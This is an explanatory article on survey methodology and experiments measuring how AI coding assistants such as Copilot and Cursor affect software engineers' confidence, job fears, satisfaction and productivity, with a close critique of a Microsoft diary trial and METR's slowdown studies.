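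In a separate question, 41% were at least moderately worried about being laid off in the next year. Segal and Rachitsky conclude that people fear layoffs but mostly don't blame AI for them. They may be right, but the gap between 41% and 22% may partly reflect the question format. People rated their worry about layoffs, but for AI they chose from a list of worries, so someone with a moderate fear of AI might not have selected it.

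An engineer who can't sleep because of a coming layoff may give the same answers on a burnout scale as one who can't sleep because an agent produces more code than they can review.

### Engineers who are both excited and worried

As an invented example, suppose that 100 engineers start using a coding agent. Forty are only excited, 14 are only worried, 30 are both, and 16 are neither. Three researchers survey all 100.

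| Question format | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate items, "I am excited" and "I am worried" | 70% excited, 44% worried |
| One forced choice, "Are you excited or worried?" | 63% excited, 37% worried |
| Two separate items, with the answers matched for each person | 40% only excited, 14% only worried, 30% both, 16% neither |

The forced choice makes the 46 engineers who feel both excited and worried, or neither, pick one. If they split evenly, the totals are 40 + 23 = 63 excited and 14 + 23 = 37 worried. The workforce then looks divided into two separate groups, and the result doesn't show that 30 engineers feel both.

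The separate items are better but still don't show exactly how many engineers feel both. The number must be at least 14 out of 100, because 70 and 44 add up to 114, and it could be as high as 44. To find it, the researchers would have to match each person's two answers.

Forced choices can also misreport change. Suppose that a year later, ten of the engineers who were only excited have also begun to worry, and nobody has become less excited. Separate items would correctly show 70% excited and 54% worried. The forced choice would now split 56 people between the two answers and show 58% excited, a false drop of five points.

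Segal and Rachitsky used both single-choice and multiple-choice questions. One question asked how working with AI had changed people's view of themselves as professionals and allowed one answer, such as "amplified" or "diminished". One respondent wrote that they felt "amplified and destabilized at the same time", which no single option could express. When people could tick any number of emotions, 77% picked at least one positive and one negative emotion. The long list probably raised that share, since the average respondent ticked more than five emotions. The share also includes mild conflicts, such as being both curious and tired, alongside stronger ones, such as being both excited and afraid of dismissal.

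### When the scale runs out

A *ceiling effect* occurs when people start too close to the top of a scale to move up much. Suppose ten engineers rate "I possess a unique set of technical skills" before they get an AI tool, and the highest possible rating is 5. Six answer 5 and four answer 4, for an average of 4.6. If the tool makes all ten feel more skilled, only four can give a higher rating, so the average can rise by at most 0.4. If it makes all ten feel less skilled, each can drop a full point, and the average would fall to 3.6.

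When many engineers already rate their self-worth near the top of the scale, researchers are more likely to miss an increase than a decrease, which biases the results against finding empowerment. Items about worry have the opposite problem, because an engineer who starts at 1 on fear of obsolescence can't report becoming less afraid. Finer scales help with both problems, as do items that fewer people give the top or bottom score at the start.

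Pluralsight tested a 90-minute workshop with 32 of its own staff, asking software teams to imagine how adopting AI might go wrong. Ratings of the teams' learning culture rose by only 0.27 points and ratings of belonging by 0.44. Pluralsight noted that the teams had started "nearly at the top of the scale", which left little room for ratings to rise. It also blamed the small sample, but this is less convincing because a small sample makes a result less certain and doesn't explain why the gains were small.

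### When the employer runs the survey

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Three of the four researchers in the Microsoft trial worked for Microsoft, whose subsidiary makes Copilot, and participants agreed to let the researchers see records of their coding activity. An engineer in that position may praise the tool more warmly than they would to a friend, and may hesitate to admit feeling replaceable for fear that others will see them that way.

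The control group protects against part of this. Its members had the same employer and the same reasons to look confident, so the pressure should raise agreement with "I cannot be replaced by AI" in both groups and largely cancel out when they are compared. But the share of engineers who agreed with the statement at the start could still be inflated, and the comparison helps less with opinions of Copilot, because only one group had just received it.

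In Pluralsight's workshop study, the researchers wrote a report for every team and shared a summary of the results with the company's engineering leaders. A member of a small team might well rate their fear lower if they know the boss will read the average. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. De Souza Santos and colleagues collected answers anonymously, mostly through an online recruitment platform, and still list social desirability as a limitation of their study.

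### The same people or new ones

In a *panel*, researchers survey the same people more than once, so they can see who changed their mind. The Microsoft trial was a three-week panel. Stack Overflow instead recruits new volunteers every year, so its results can change from year to year either because people feel differently or because different people answered.

Managers made up 15% of Stack Overflow's 2025 sample, up from 13% the year before, which Stack Overflow attributed to more experienced respondents. If managers worry less about AI than the people they manage, this increase would make the average engineer look calmer even if nobody had changed their mind. The definition of a professional can also change. According to Our World in Data, respondents described themselves as developers "by profession" until 2025, but in 2026 the closest available group was people who create code as a primary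 part of their job.

Mistakes about who is in a sample can reverse a trend. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% of respondents did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of unconcerned people among those learning to program rose from 57.9% to 63.6%. But all three of its 2025 percentages for learners match those for all respondents to the decimal. The article therefore probably compares learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025, in which case the rise is not evidence of a change among learners.

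Panels also have a weakness: people drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. An engineer who gives up programming because of AI will probably stop answering questions about programming. Yearly surveys can lose the same people. Someone who has lost a job to AI can't report that AI threatens their current job, so the share of worried engineers could fall because those with the most reason to worry have left the sample.

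## The Microsoft trial that set the two hypotheses against each other

Butler and colleagues ran the Microsoft trial in the summer of 2023 and presented the results in May 2025 at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Ottawa. Dropout was a serious problem, with more than half of the engineers who joined missing from the final sample.

The engineers worked on more than a billion lines of code, some of it in files 35 years old. Several complained that Copilot did badly with less common languages and file types. Copilot may therefore have worked less well for them than it would for someone starting a new project in a popular language.

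### From 10,000 engineers to 106

Butler and colleagues began with a list of 10,000 randomly chosen engineers from around the company.

| Stage | Engineers |
|---|---|
| On the recruitment list | 10,000 |
| Completed the first survey | 337 |
| Agreed to join the trial | 269 |
| Worked in a country where the trial could run | 228 |
| Wrote at least one diary, completed the last survey and followed instructions | 106 |

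The random list did little to make the final sample representative, because only about 3% of the people on it completed the first survey. Engineers who were too busy to answer, or too uneasy about AI to discuss it with their employer's researchers, would be missing from the results. Junior engineers also dropped out more often. Of the 50 who joined, 19 (38%) were in the final sample, compared with 87 of the 178 senior and principal engineers (49%).

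The researchers first put engineers who had already used Copilot for a few weeks or more in a *continuing* group, which kept using it. They then randomly assigned everyone else to a treatment group, which got Copilot, or a control group, which did not. Engineers who had installed Copilot and "played around a little" counted as having no experience, so some of the treatment group had already tried it briefly.

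They used *block randomisation*, sorting participants into blocks by gender and by how much they already liked and trusted AI coding tools, then assigning them by chance within each block. Otherwise, most of the sceptics might have landed in one group, and sceptics' opinions of a tool have more room to improve.

| Final sample | Treatment | Control | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 35 | 29 | 42 |
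| Women | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Juniors | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Managers | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The researchers balanced the groups by gender, but they acknowledge that excluding people who did not follow the instructions disturbed the balance. Women make up 29% of the final treatment group but only 10% of the control group. The treatment group also has only five juniors, too few to show how juniors reacted. This matters because Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower the pay of junior engineers in particular.

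### Three weeks of diaries

For three weeks, the treatment group was supposed to use Copilot and the control group to avoid all generative AI coding tools. Every day, the researchers messaged each participant on Microsoft Teams to ask for a short diary entry. Everyone rated their energy and productivity and described their day. The treatment group also explained how they had used AI, and the control group how they might have used it.

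Participants wrote 1,235 entries, an average of 8.37 each. That works out to about 148 people, so roughly 40 of the diarists are not in the final sample. The groups wrote similar numbers of entries per person, which is reassuring because a group that had tired of the trial would probably have written less.

Copilot users reported using AI in 56% of their entries, which would be about eight days for someone who worked all 15. On the other days they were in meetings, planning, answering email or working on files that Copilot handled badly. Butler and colleagues also cite a study in which developers spent 21% of their time writing code, which would be about 25 hours over the whole trial for an engineer with a 40-hour week.

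In the entries, an engineer's opinion could change a lot from one day to the next. Participant 259 was delighted one day by "amazingly accurate suggestions". In the last survey, the same person recalled fewer than five times in three weeks when Copilot had given an answer they would otherwise have looked up, and thought that beyond this it had only saved some typing. Participant 129 got "super excited" when Copilot produced a whole function, then found that Copilot had made up some of the names in it.

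The researchers also collected *telemetry*, automatic records of activity such as code changes and time spent in the programming environment. It covered the six weeks before the trial and the three weeks of the trial.

### Confident engineers, sceptical about the tool

Most of the 228 engineers who joined were confident in their skills and jobs. In the first survey, 88% agreed that they were highly trained and 87% that they had a unique set of technical skills, while 94% believed that their work mattered and 78% felt secure in their role. On scales from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 4.08 for energy at work, 3.98 for fulfilment and 3.96 for productivity. A smaller share, 65%, agreed that AI could not replace them.

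Energy and fulfilment started so close to the ceiling that they had little room to rise, so the lack of a significant fall matters more than the lack of a rise.

Fear was not among the most common reasons engineers gave for not having tried Copilot. The top reasons were lack of time (17%) and doubts that it would work well (12%). Some engineers didn't know they had access to it, and 6% did not want to pay for it, although the company provided it free. *Generative AI in Real-World Workplaces* (Jaffe, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar order of worries in a separate survey of 800 Microsoft developers, where the most common was that AI might not help as much as expected (29%), while 10% worried about job security. Both groups knew that the company wanted them to use its tools, and may have found it easier to say they were too busy than to admit they were afraid.

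Among engineers who had used Copilot before the trial, 86% found AI tools useful and 72% liked using them, compared with 44% and 43% of those who hadn't. Using Copilot might have improved their opinion of AI tools, or the engineers who expected to like it might have been the first to try it, and only random assignment can separate those explanations.

### Liking the tool more and feeling the same about work

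After three weeks, the treatment group's average rating of "I like using AI coding tools" had risen from 2.72 to 3.61, and its average rating of "AI coding tools are useful" had risen from 2.93 to 3.51. Both changes were *statistically significant*, meaning that changes this large would be unlikely by chance alone. The rating for whether the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, just short of significance, and trust did not change significantly.

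Part of the increase in liking may come from the wording. Someone who has never used an AI coding tool can hardly agree that they like *using* one, so they may give a low rating at first and a higher one later without changing their opinion much. The usefulness statement doesn't have this problem, so its smaller rise may be the better estimate of how much Copilot improved people's opinions.

A more important problem is that Butler and colleagues tested each group's change separately and did not report the control group's ratings of liking and usefulness. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, explain why such tests can mislead. In one of their examples, wrinkles improved significantly in the group using an anti-ageing cream but not in the placebo group, and the media celebrated the cream even though the difference between the groups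 was not significant.

The two statisticians simulated 10,000 trials with 30 people in each of two groups, close to the size of the Microsoft groups. They set the same true improvement for both groups, so the treatment had no effect. In 37% of the trials, the improvement was significant in one group and not in the other. Comparing the groups directly would have shown a significant difference in only about 5%.

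Even so, Copilot very probably accounts for much of the increase in liking. Butler and colleagues reported no other significant changes in either group, which limits how much the control group's rating could have changed. If individual changes varied by about a point, which is a guess, a group of 29 could have risen by almost 0.4 without reaching significance. Copilot would then account for at least 0.5 of the 0.89 increase. By the same calculation, it would account for only about 0.2 of the 0.58 increase in usefulness, so that finding is less certain.

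Engineers' feelings about their work did not change significantly, and neither did their agreement with "I cannot be replaced by AI". The two hypotheses predicted different results for these ratings, and neither gained support. The paper gives no averages for them after the trial, so readers can't distinguish a small drop in confidence about being irreplaceable from no drop.

### The rise in "unique skills"

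Agreement with one statement about the engineers themselves, "I possess a unique set of technical skills," rose significantly in the treatment group. It also rose in the control group, so the increase may not be evidence for the empowerment hypothesis.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 4.22 | 4.46 | 0.24 |
| Control group | 4.23 | 4.46 | 0.23 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.01 |

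The last line is a *difference in differences*. The control group's change shows what would probably have happened without Copilot, so subtracting it from the treatment group's change leaves the part that Copilot could have caused:

(4.46 − 4.22) − (4.46 − 4.23) = 0.24 − 0.23 = 0.01

That is almost nothing on a scale from 1 to 5, and it is uncertain because the groups are small. The significance levels that Butler and colleagues report (0.05 for the treatment group and 0.02 for the control group) imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points in either direction. Copilot might therefore have raised or lowered engineers' view of their skills by as much as 0.3 points, equivalent to three in ten engineers moving a full point in the same direction. The trial can rule out a large effect but not a moderate one.

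Butler and colleagues welcomed the results as a sign that using the tools "helps developers feel more comfortable with them and confident in themselves". The claim about comfort has some support, but the control group's results contradict the claim about confidence. Engineers who were told not to use AI became just as confident in their skills as those who used it.

The researchers suggest another explanation, which fits both groups: engineers may have become more confident in themselves as they learned from that summer's AI news what the tools could not do. If so, they should also have become more confident that AI could not replace them, since that statement is more directly about AI's limits. Their agreement with it did not change significantly in either group.

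The diaries are another possible cause. Both groups described their work every day for three weeks, which might have reminded them how much they know. Control engineers also had to think about how AI could have helped them, and they must often have concluded that it couldn't. A third group that answered both surveys but kept no diary would have shown whether the diaries mattered.

The result may also be due to chance. The surveys contained many statements, and the more statements researchers test, the more likely one is to change even if the tools had no effect.

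### No measurable change in output

Butler and colleagues used the same method on the telemetry, subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's for six measures, including code changes, pull requests and time spent developing. None of the differences was significant. For code changes, they estimated that the trial had a 6% chance of detecting a real effect, known as its *power*.

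The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without Copilot both groups would have changed by the same amount. The researchers thought their data supported this assumption because the groups already differed before the trial, with the treatment group spending more time in its tools. But an initial gap doesn't show whether the gap would have stayed the same. The six weeks of earlier records could have shown whether it had been stable from week to week. Even a stable gap wouldn't prove the assumption, according to *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026), because trends that were parallel before a treatment can diverge afterwards. Random assignment normally makes the assumption plausible without that check, but less so once people have dropped out unevenly.

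*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines three much larger trials, reports a 26% increase in output, so a lack of effect in the Microsoft trial would be surprising. The Microsoft trial was probably too small to detect such a gain. Jaffe and colleagues also note that people tend to report saving more time with AI than telemetry shows. Engineers who felt faster after three weeks may have been right, but the records don't show it.

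Jaffe and colleagues describe another Microsoft study that applied the method to feelings, with more than 30,000 engineers. Some of them started using Copilot between two rounds of the company's staff survey, which measured satisfaction with the systems they use to build software on a scale from 0 to 200. Relative to engineers who had not started, their satisfaction changed by between −2 and +4.1 points. The difference was not statistically significant, and even a 4.1-point gain would be small. The engineers chose whether to use Copilot, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But it suggests that the small size of the diary trial is not the only reason engineers' wider feelings about work hardly moved.

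### The 84% and the 66%

The trial's most often repeated figures come from the written answers in its last survey. According to Butler and colleagues' abstract, 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, and 66% noted a shift in their feelings about that work.

The 84% is a share of labels, not of participants. The researchers read 99 answers about how AI tools had changed people's work and labelled each theme they found. Some answers touched on several themes, so there were 129 labels, 84% of them positive. An engineer who mentioned faster coding, fewer web searches and an easier start in a new language could count three times, while one who wrote that nothing had changed counted once.

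The mistake makes little difference to the number here. About 21 labels were negative or recorded no change. Even if each came from a different person who reported nothing positive, 78 of the 99 respondents (79%) would still have mentioned something positive.

Most of the positive answers described saving time or writing less repetitive code rather than feeling more valuable. The final sample contained only 77 Copilot users, 35 in the treatment group and 42 in the continuing group, so at least 22 of the 99 answers must have come from other people, such as control engineers or people the researchers had excluded. The 42 continuing users had chosen Copilot before the trial began, so their enthusiasm can't be credited to the trial.

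The 66% comes from 88 answers to a question about how the tools had affected people's feelings about their work and workplace. It counts changes in either direction, so it includes both engineers who were more excited and engineers who feared falling behind. The paper also reports that 38% noticed no change, or none yet. The two figures add up to 104%, perhaps because a few answers fit both descriptions.

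Among those who did notice a change, the most common was greater satisfaction, followed by less boredom. Participant 125 wrote, "I feel less stressed now. Its like I have a 24x7 companion". Some engineers felt less threatened than before, while others expected companies to need fewer engineers. The paper doesn't report how many people felt threatened, so it's unclear how common each reaction was.

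One worry in the answers fits neither hypothesis neatly. Participant 245 feared that engineers who use code they don't understand would gradually stop understanding the whole system, and warned, "These are dangerous waters we are sailing into". An engineer whose job is safe could share that fear, because it concerns the quality of the craft.

Newsletters for engineering managers repeated the headline figures without these qualifications. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?* misreported the 84% as the share of people who said Copilot had improved how they worked. It added that users felt "more energized", although ratings of how engineers felt at work had not changed significantly, and described all three groups as randomly assigned. Engineering Enablement's *Findings from Microsoft’s 3-week study on Copilot use* was more careful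 about worries, mentioning the urge to learn new skills, but repeated the 66% without the 38%. A manager who read only these summaries would think the trial supported the empowerment hypothesis much more strongly than it did.

### Who is missing from the final sample

About a quarter of the treatment group never used generative AI during the trial, and about a quarter of the control group tried it despite the instructions. The researchers excluded these participants from the final sample.

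According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, leaving out people who did not follow instructions can undo the benefits of random assignment. The usual recommendation is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. In an invented example, 40 engineers get a tool. Thirty use it and like it one point more, while ten never open it and don't change their minds. Average liking rises by 1 point among the users but by only 0.75 among all 40. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool for a whole department would want the second number.

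The exclusions probably also made the groups less alike. Engineers who got Copilot but ignored it for three weeks were presumably less interested in it than the rest, and control engineers who tried AI anyway were presumably more interested. Removing these engineers would leave the treatment group more interested than the control group, which would exaggerate Copilot's effect on liking.

The direction of the bias is harder to guess for fear. Some engineers might have ignored Copilot because the idea of it upset them, in which case the trial lost some of the people the replacement hypothesis is about. But others ignored it because they had a busy month, and losing them would not matter much.

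Dropout was probably heavier among the randomised engineers than in the trial as a whole. About 16% of the 228, or roughly 36 people, were regular users at the start. That leaves about 190 whom the researchers could have randomised, and only 64 of them are in the final treatment and control groups. The estimate is rough because the final continuing group has 42 members, not 36, so either it includes some lighter users or the 16% was calculated from a different set of people.

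The reported averages don't match the final sample exactly either. The treatment group's starting average for unique skills is given as 4.22, but 35 whole-number ratings can't produce that figure, since a total of 147 gives 4.20 and a total of 148 gives 4.23. The averages therefore probably cover a somewhat different set of people, perhaps including some who did not follow instructions. This is unlikely to change the main pattern, since both groups' ratings moved together, but readers can't tell exactly whose feelings some of the results describe.

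### An early assistant, tested by the company that sells it

Microsoft had a financial interest in a favourable result. Jaffe and colleagues, whose editors include Butler, acknowledge that the company has this interest in its research on AI and productivity. The diary trial's researchers published several results unfavourable to Copilot, including no gain in output and no change in trust. Readers have more reason to be wary of the abstract's percentages than of the ratings.

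The researchers thought that three weeks might have been too short. They cite later Microsoft research in which users of another Copilot product, for office work, took about 11 weeks to notice that they were more productive. Feelings may take as long to settle, in either direction. In the office product's survey, people who had used it for more than ten weeks agreed slightly more that it helped them enjoy their work than people who had used it for three to six weeks (averages of 3.6 and 3.4). But these were different people, and those who disliked the product may have stopped using it before the tenth week. Fear of replacement might grow even more slowly, because it depends partly on whether the employer keeps hiring, which no one can find out in three weeks.

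The trial shows fairly clearly that experienced engineers at one company, most of them confident from the start, liked a coding assistant more after using it. Their opinion of themselves did not change much more than that of colleagues without it. The trial doesn't show whether junior engineers reacted differently, or whether the engineers who dropped out were the ones who were afraid.

The trial also concerns a particular generation of tool. GitHub (2023) had only begun to offer Copilot Chat, the version that answers questions in ordinary words, as a public test for business customers in July 2023. Participant 129, who had sighed over the invented names in the function Copilot wrote, also felt sure that no AI tool could replace them yet. Seeing those mistakes seems to have helped that engineer feel safe. If Copilot's mistakes are what reassured people in 2023, a more accurate tool would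 reassure them less.

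## Other experiments on how AI tools change feelings about work

Several experiments with AI coding tools have been larger than the Microsoft diary trial, but they mostly measured what engineers produced. Their evidence about feelings is indirect, such as how many engineers ignored a tool their employer gave them or refused to work without one.

### The biggest trials measured output

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) is a one-day trial at a large Indian IT services firm, registered in August 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work with no AI, with Copilot and a weaker model, or with Copilot and a choice of weaker and stronger models. Participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden automatic tests scored their code. That score is the main outcome, and all nine confirmatory hypotheses are about it. The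 registration contains no results yet.

The scores could still show whether engineers have reason to feel replaceable. More than 2,500 of the employees work in areas such as sales and marketing and typically can't code. All of them got AI, because the researchers thought that setting them programming tasks without it would be "unfair and demotivating". If these employees score almost as well as the firm's developers, employers could hire less expert people for programming jobs, and Autor and Thompson expect existing workers' pay to suffer when that happens. Bennett and colleagues also predict that the benefit of AI depends more on reasoning and memory than on coding knowledge and experience. If they are right, Ruth's twelve years with the payment system would set her apart less than they used to.

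*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines three trials that companies ran to decide how widely to use Copilot. The rise in the table is for developers who actually used Copilot, and the standard error roughly measures how far chance could have moved the estimate.

| Company | Start | Developers analysed | Time before the control group got Copilot | Rise in pull requests (standard error) |
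|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 | 1,521 | 8 months | 27% (13) |
| Accenture | July 2023 | 316 | 4 months | 18% (19) |
| Anonymous electronics manufacturer | Autumn 2023 | 3,030 | Up to 6 weeks | 54% (43) |
| Combined | | 4,867 | | 26% (10) |

The combined estimate is compatible with effects from about 6% to 46%. Besides pull requests, Cui and colleagues measured smaller code updates, how often developers compiled their code, how often compiling succeeded, and how they used Copilot. None of these outcomes measures satisfaction, confidence or job security.

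Take-up of Copilot is limited evidence of engineers' attitudes. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Two reminder emails several months later raised the share to 42.5%. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of engineers never tried Copilot, although it was free to them and worked inside the software they already used. Usage records can't show whether any of them were afraid of it.

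Microsoft ended its trial because engineers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. That is some evidence of enthusiasm, but people can also want a tool out of fear. An engineer who expects companies to keep only those who are good with AI has a strong reason to ask for it.

Newer employees at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot than longer-tenured ones (82% against 72%). Their output also seemed to rise more, by 27% to 39% depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for longer-tenured employees, though the difference could be due to chance. These gains don't show that newer employees felt more secure, since Copilot could also help more people enter the field and compete with them.

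### Why 90% of Copilot users said they were more fulfilled

GitHub's *Research* (2024), a blog post about Copilot at Accenture, reports that 90% of developers felt more fulfilled in their job when using Copilot and 95% enjoyed coding more with its help. The post also describes a randomised trial, but these percentages come from a survey of Copilot users only, so they don't compare engineers who had Copilot with engineers who didn't. GitHub doesn't report how many people answered the survey.

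Engineers who never tried Copilot, or tried it and gave up, were unlikely to be in that survey. In the Accenture trial that Cui and colleagues analysed, 69% of the engineers with access had adopted Copilot by April 2024. If 90% of those adopters felt more fulfilled and the other engineers felt no different, about 62% of all the engineers with access would have felt more fulfilled.

The survey also required people to compare how they felt with how they thought they would feel without Copilot. A control group replaces that guess with answers from people who don't have the tool. Without one, Butler and colleagues would have credited Copilot with a rise in confidence that also occurred among people who didn't have it.

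GitHub found that people who used Copilot more than two days a week reported larger gains in fulfilment than people who used it less, and presents this as a direct link between use and fulfilment. But people who enjoy a tool tend to use it more, so the same pattern would appear even if using it more did not increase their fulfilment.

The post's evidence on quality has a similar problem. It cites an 84% increase in successful builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) as a sign of better code. In what is probably the same trial, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot users made 92% more builds and that the share that succeeded fell by 17%. The engineers had more successful builds mainly because they attempted more of them.

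Later research on agents found equally enthusiastic ratings but had no control group. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers rated how much they enjoyed coding with agents compared with coding without them, and the average was 5.11 out of 6. One felt it was "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". The developers enjoyed working with agents as long as they stayed in charge, and were less keen on handing work over completely. The ratings show that many agent users like agents, but not how an engineer who avoids them would feel after having to use one.

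A small experiment provides better evidence that AI can make programming itself more satisfying. *Echoes of AI* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Weber and colleagues had 24 people complete three Python tasks. Participants got more done and were more satisfied when they used either of the two kinds of AI help tested. Each person worked under every condition, so differences between enthusiasts and sceptics can't explain the result. But participants knew when they were using AI, and being satisfied with a short exercise is different from being satisfied with a job.

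### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared how fast engineers thought they worked with how fast they actually worked. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) that the developers had contributed to for an average of five years.

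Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat tool and agent. In total, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results amount to this:

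| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The measured slowdown of 19% is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had experienced. They predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, but misjudged how AI affected their speed.

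One possible reason is that the work felt easier. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. One said that using AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers' misjudgement of their speed is the only reason so many kept using it.

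The empowerment hypothesis is about feelings, so it could be true even if engineers are wrong about their speed. But Becker and colleagues didn't ask about energy or self-worth. One developer who used AI "didn't really think about some of the problems". An engineer like Ruth, who takes pride in working problems out, might find working that way easier but not rewarding. Confidence based on a mistaken sense of speed could also disappear once the engineer or their manager looks at the records.

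Overestimating how much time AI saves could also increase fear. An engineer who believes that AI saves a fifth of the time might conclude that the company needs a fifth fewer engineers. Employers could conclude the same, since experts overestimated AI too. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom Becker and colleagues asked for predictions expected it to save almost 40% of the time. Engineers could then lose their jobs even if AI is slowing them down, so they may have good reason to worry.

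Some of the developers had reason to feel secure. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and several commented that it lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code. One who maintained a very specialised part of a project was sure that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". This developer was using an agent from early 2025 and found its weaknesses reassuring, as some engineers in the Microsoft trial did with Copilot's.

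### Refusing to work without AI

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers were about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, but both results are compatible with no change or a small slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," and avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two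 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

These developers gave up paid work to avoid programming without AI, which shows how they feel in a way that ratings can't. METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour explains part of their reluctance, but its interviews and surveys suggested that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

It is less clear that this reluctance means engineers feel empowered. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, but disliking the walk doesn't mean that taking an Uber made someone feel more capable. Some engineers may avoid working by hand because AI lets them do more than ever, which would support the empowerment hypothesis. Others may have come to depend on AI and no longer trust their own skills, which would be closer to AI skill threat.

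### The next task without AI

Experiments outside software engineering suggest that using AI for one task can make the next one less enjoyable. In *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarise four studies of more than 3,500 people that they published in *Scientific Reports*. Participants wrote Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews, or brainstormed ideas. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both alone, according to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025).

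The people who used AI did better on the first task. For example, the performance reviews they wrote were longer and more analytical. But when they moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same for people who worked without AI throughout.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to AI taking over the most demanding part of the task, which is often also the most interesting. Participants also felt less in control of the result. Their sense of control, or autonomy in self-determination theory, returned when they worked alone, but their enjoyment and motivation did not.

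If engineers react similarly, using an agent all morning could leave them less motivated when debugging by hand in the afternoon. Surveys that cover only how the agent felt to use would not detect this. The effect might be strongest for people like Owen, who enjoy the demanding parts of design. It might be weaker or even reversed if AI does only boilerplate, because engineers would go from the dull part of a feature to the interesting part.

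None of the four studies was about software engineers. Participants did short writing tasks, and Liu and colleagues didn't follow them over several months. They warn that falling motivation could eventually lead to burnout, but they didn't measure this.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* supports the idea that it matters how people divide work with AI. In its writing research, people who played a passive part in the early, creative stage could end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and stronger writers may suffer more from being left out of that stage. The developers who enjoyed agents most when they stayed in charge seem to have had a similar preference. Employers who want engineers to enjoy AI should probably let them do the planning.

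### More worried and more excited at once

One of the earliest randomised experiments with ChatGPT found evidence for both hypotheses. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, did 18% better work, and became both more concerned and more excited about AI. An early version of the paper also reported that they had higher job satisfaction and more confidence in their own abilities.

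Noy and Zhang studied professionals who write, not software engineers, and ChatGPT was new to many of them. But their experiment shows that using an AI tool can cause concern and excitement at the same time.

Both feelings rose only temporarily, which may help explain why Butler and colleagues found no significant change in whether engineers thought AI could replace them. An engineer who became afraid on the second day but had calmed down by the last survey would have appeared unaffected.

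### What short trials cannot detect

Much of the fear of replacement may come from events that affect both groups in a trial, such as the AI news in the summer of 2023. In this invented example, engineers rate their fear of losing their job to AI from 1 to 5, before and after half of them get a coding agent.

| Cause of the change in fear | Engineers with the agent | Engineers without it |
|---|---|---|
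| Using the agent themselves | +0.2 | 0 |
| Seeing what AI can do in the news and at work | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Layoffs at the company | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | +1.1 | +0.9 |

The researchers would correctly report that the agent raised fear by 0.2 points, but that figure understates AI's effect. Learning what AI can do, by using it or watching it, raised fear by 0.7 points among the engineers who got the agent. If the company made the layoffs because of AI, AI would account for the full 1.1-point increase.

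Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot experiment, begun in Southeast Asia in April 2023, after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the developers taking part. Cui and colleagues found that the layoffs had affected the Copilot and control groups about equally. If surveyed about job security, the 204 remaining developers would probably have been pessimistic in both groups, and comparing them would have shown little or no effect of Copilot.

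Colleagues can also distort the comparison. An engineer in the control group who sits next to someone finishing features twice as fast with an agent may begin to feel slow and easy to replace. Even if the colleague feels the same as before, the trial would then show that engineers with the agent feel better about themselves than engineers without it, only because the control group felt worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the tool to whole teams, though engineers also talk to people in other teams. In the larger Microsoft trial, 1,130 developers were randomized by team and the other 616 individually.

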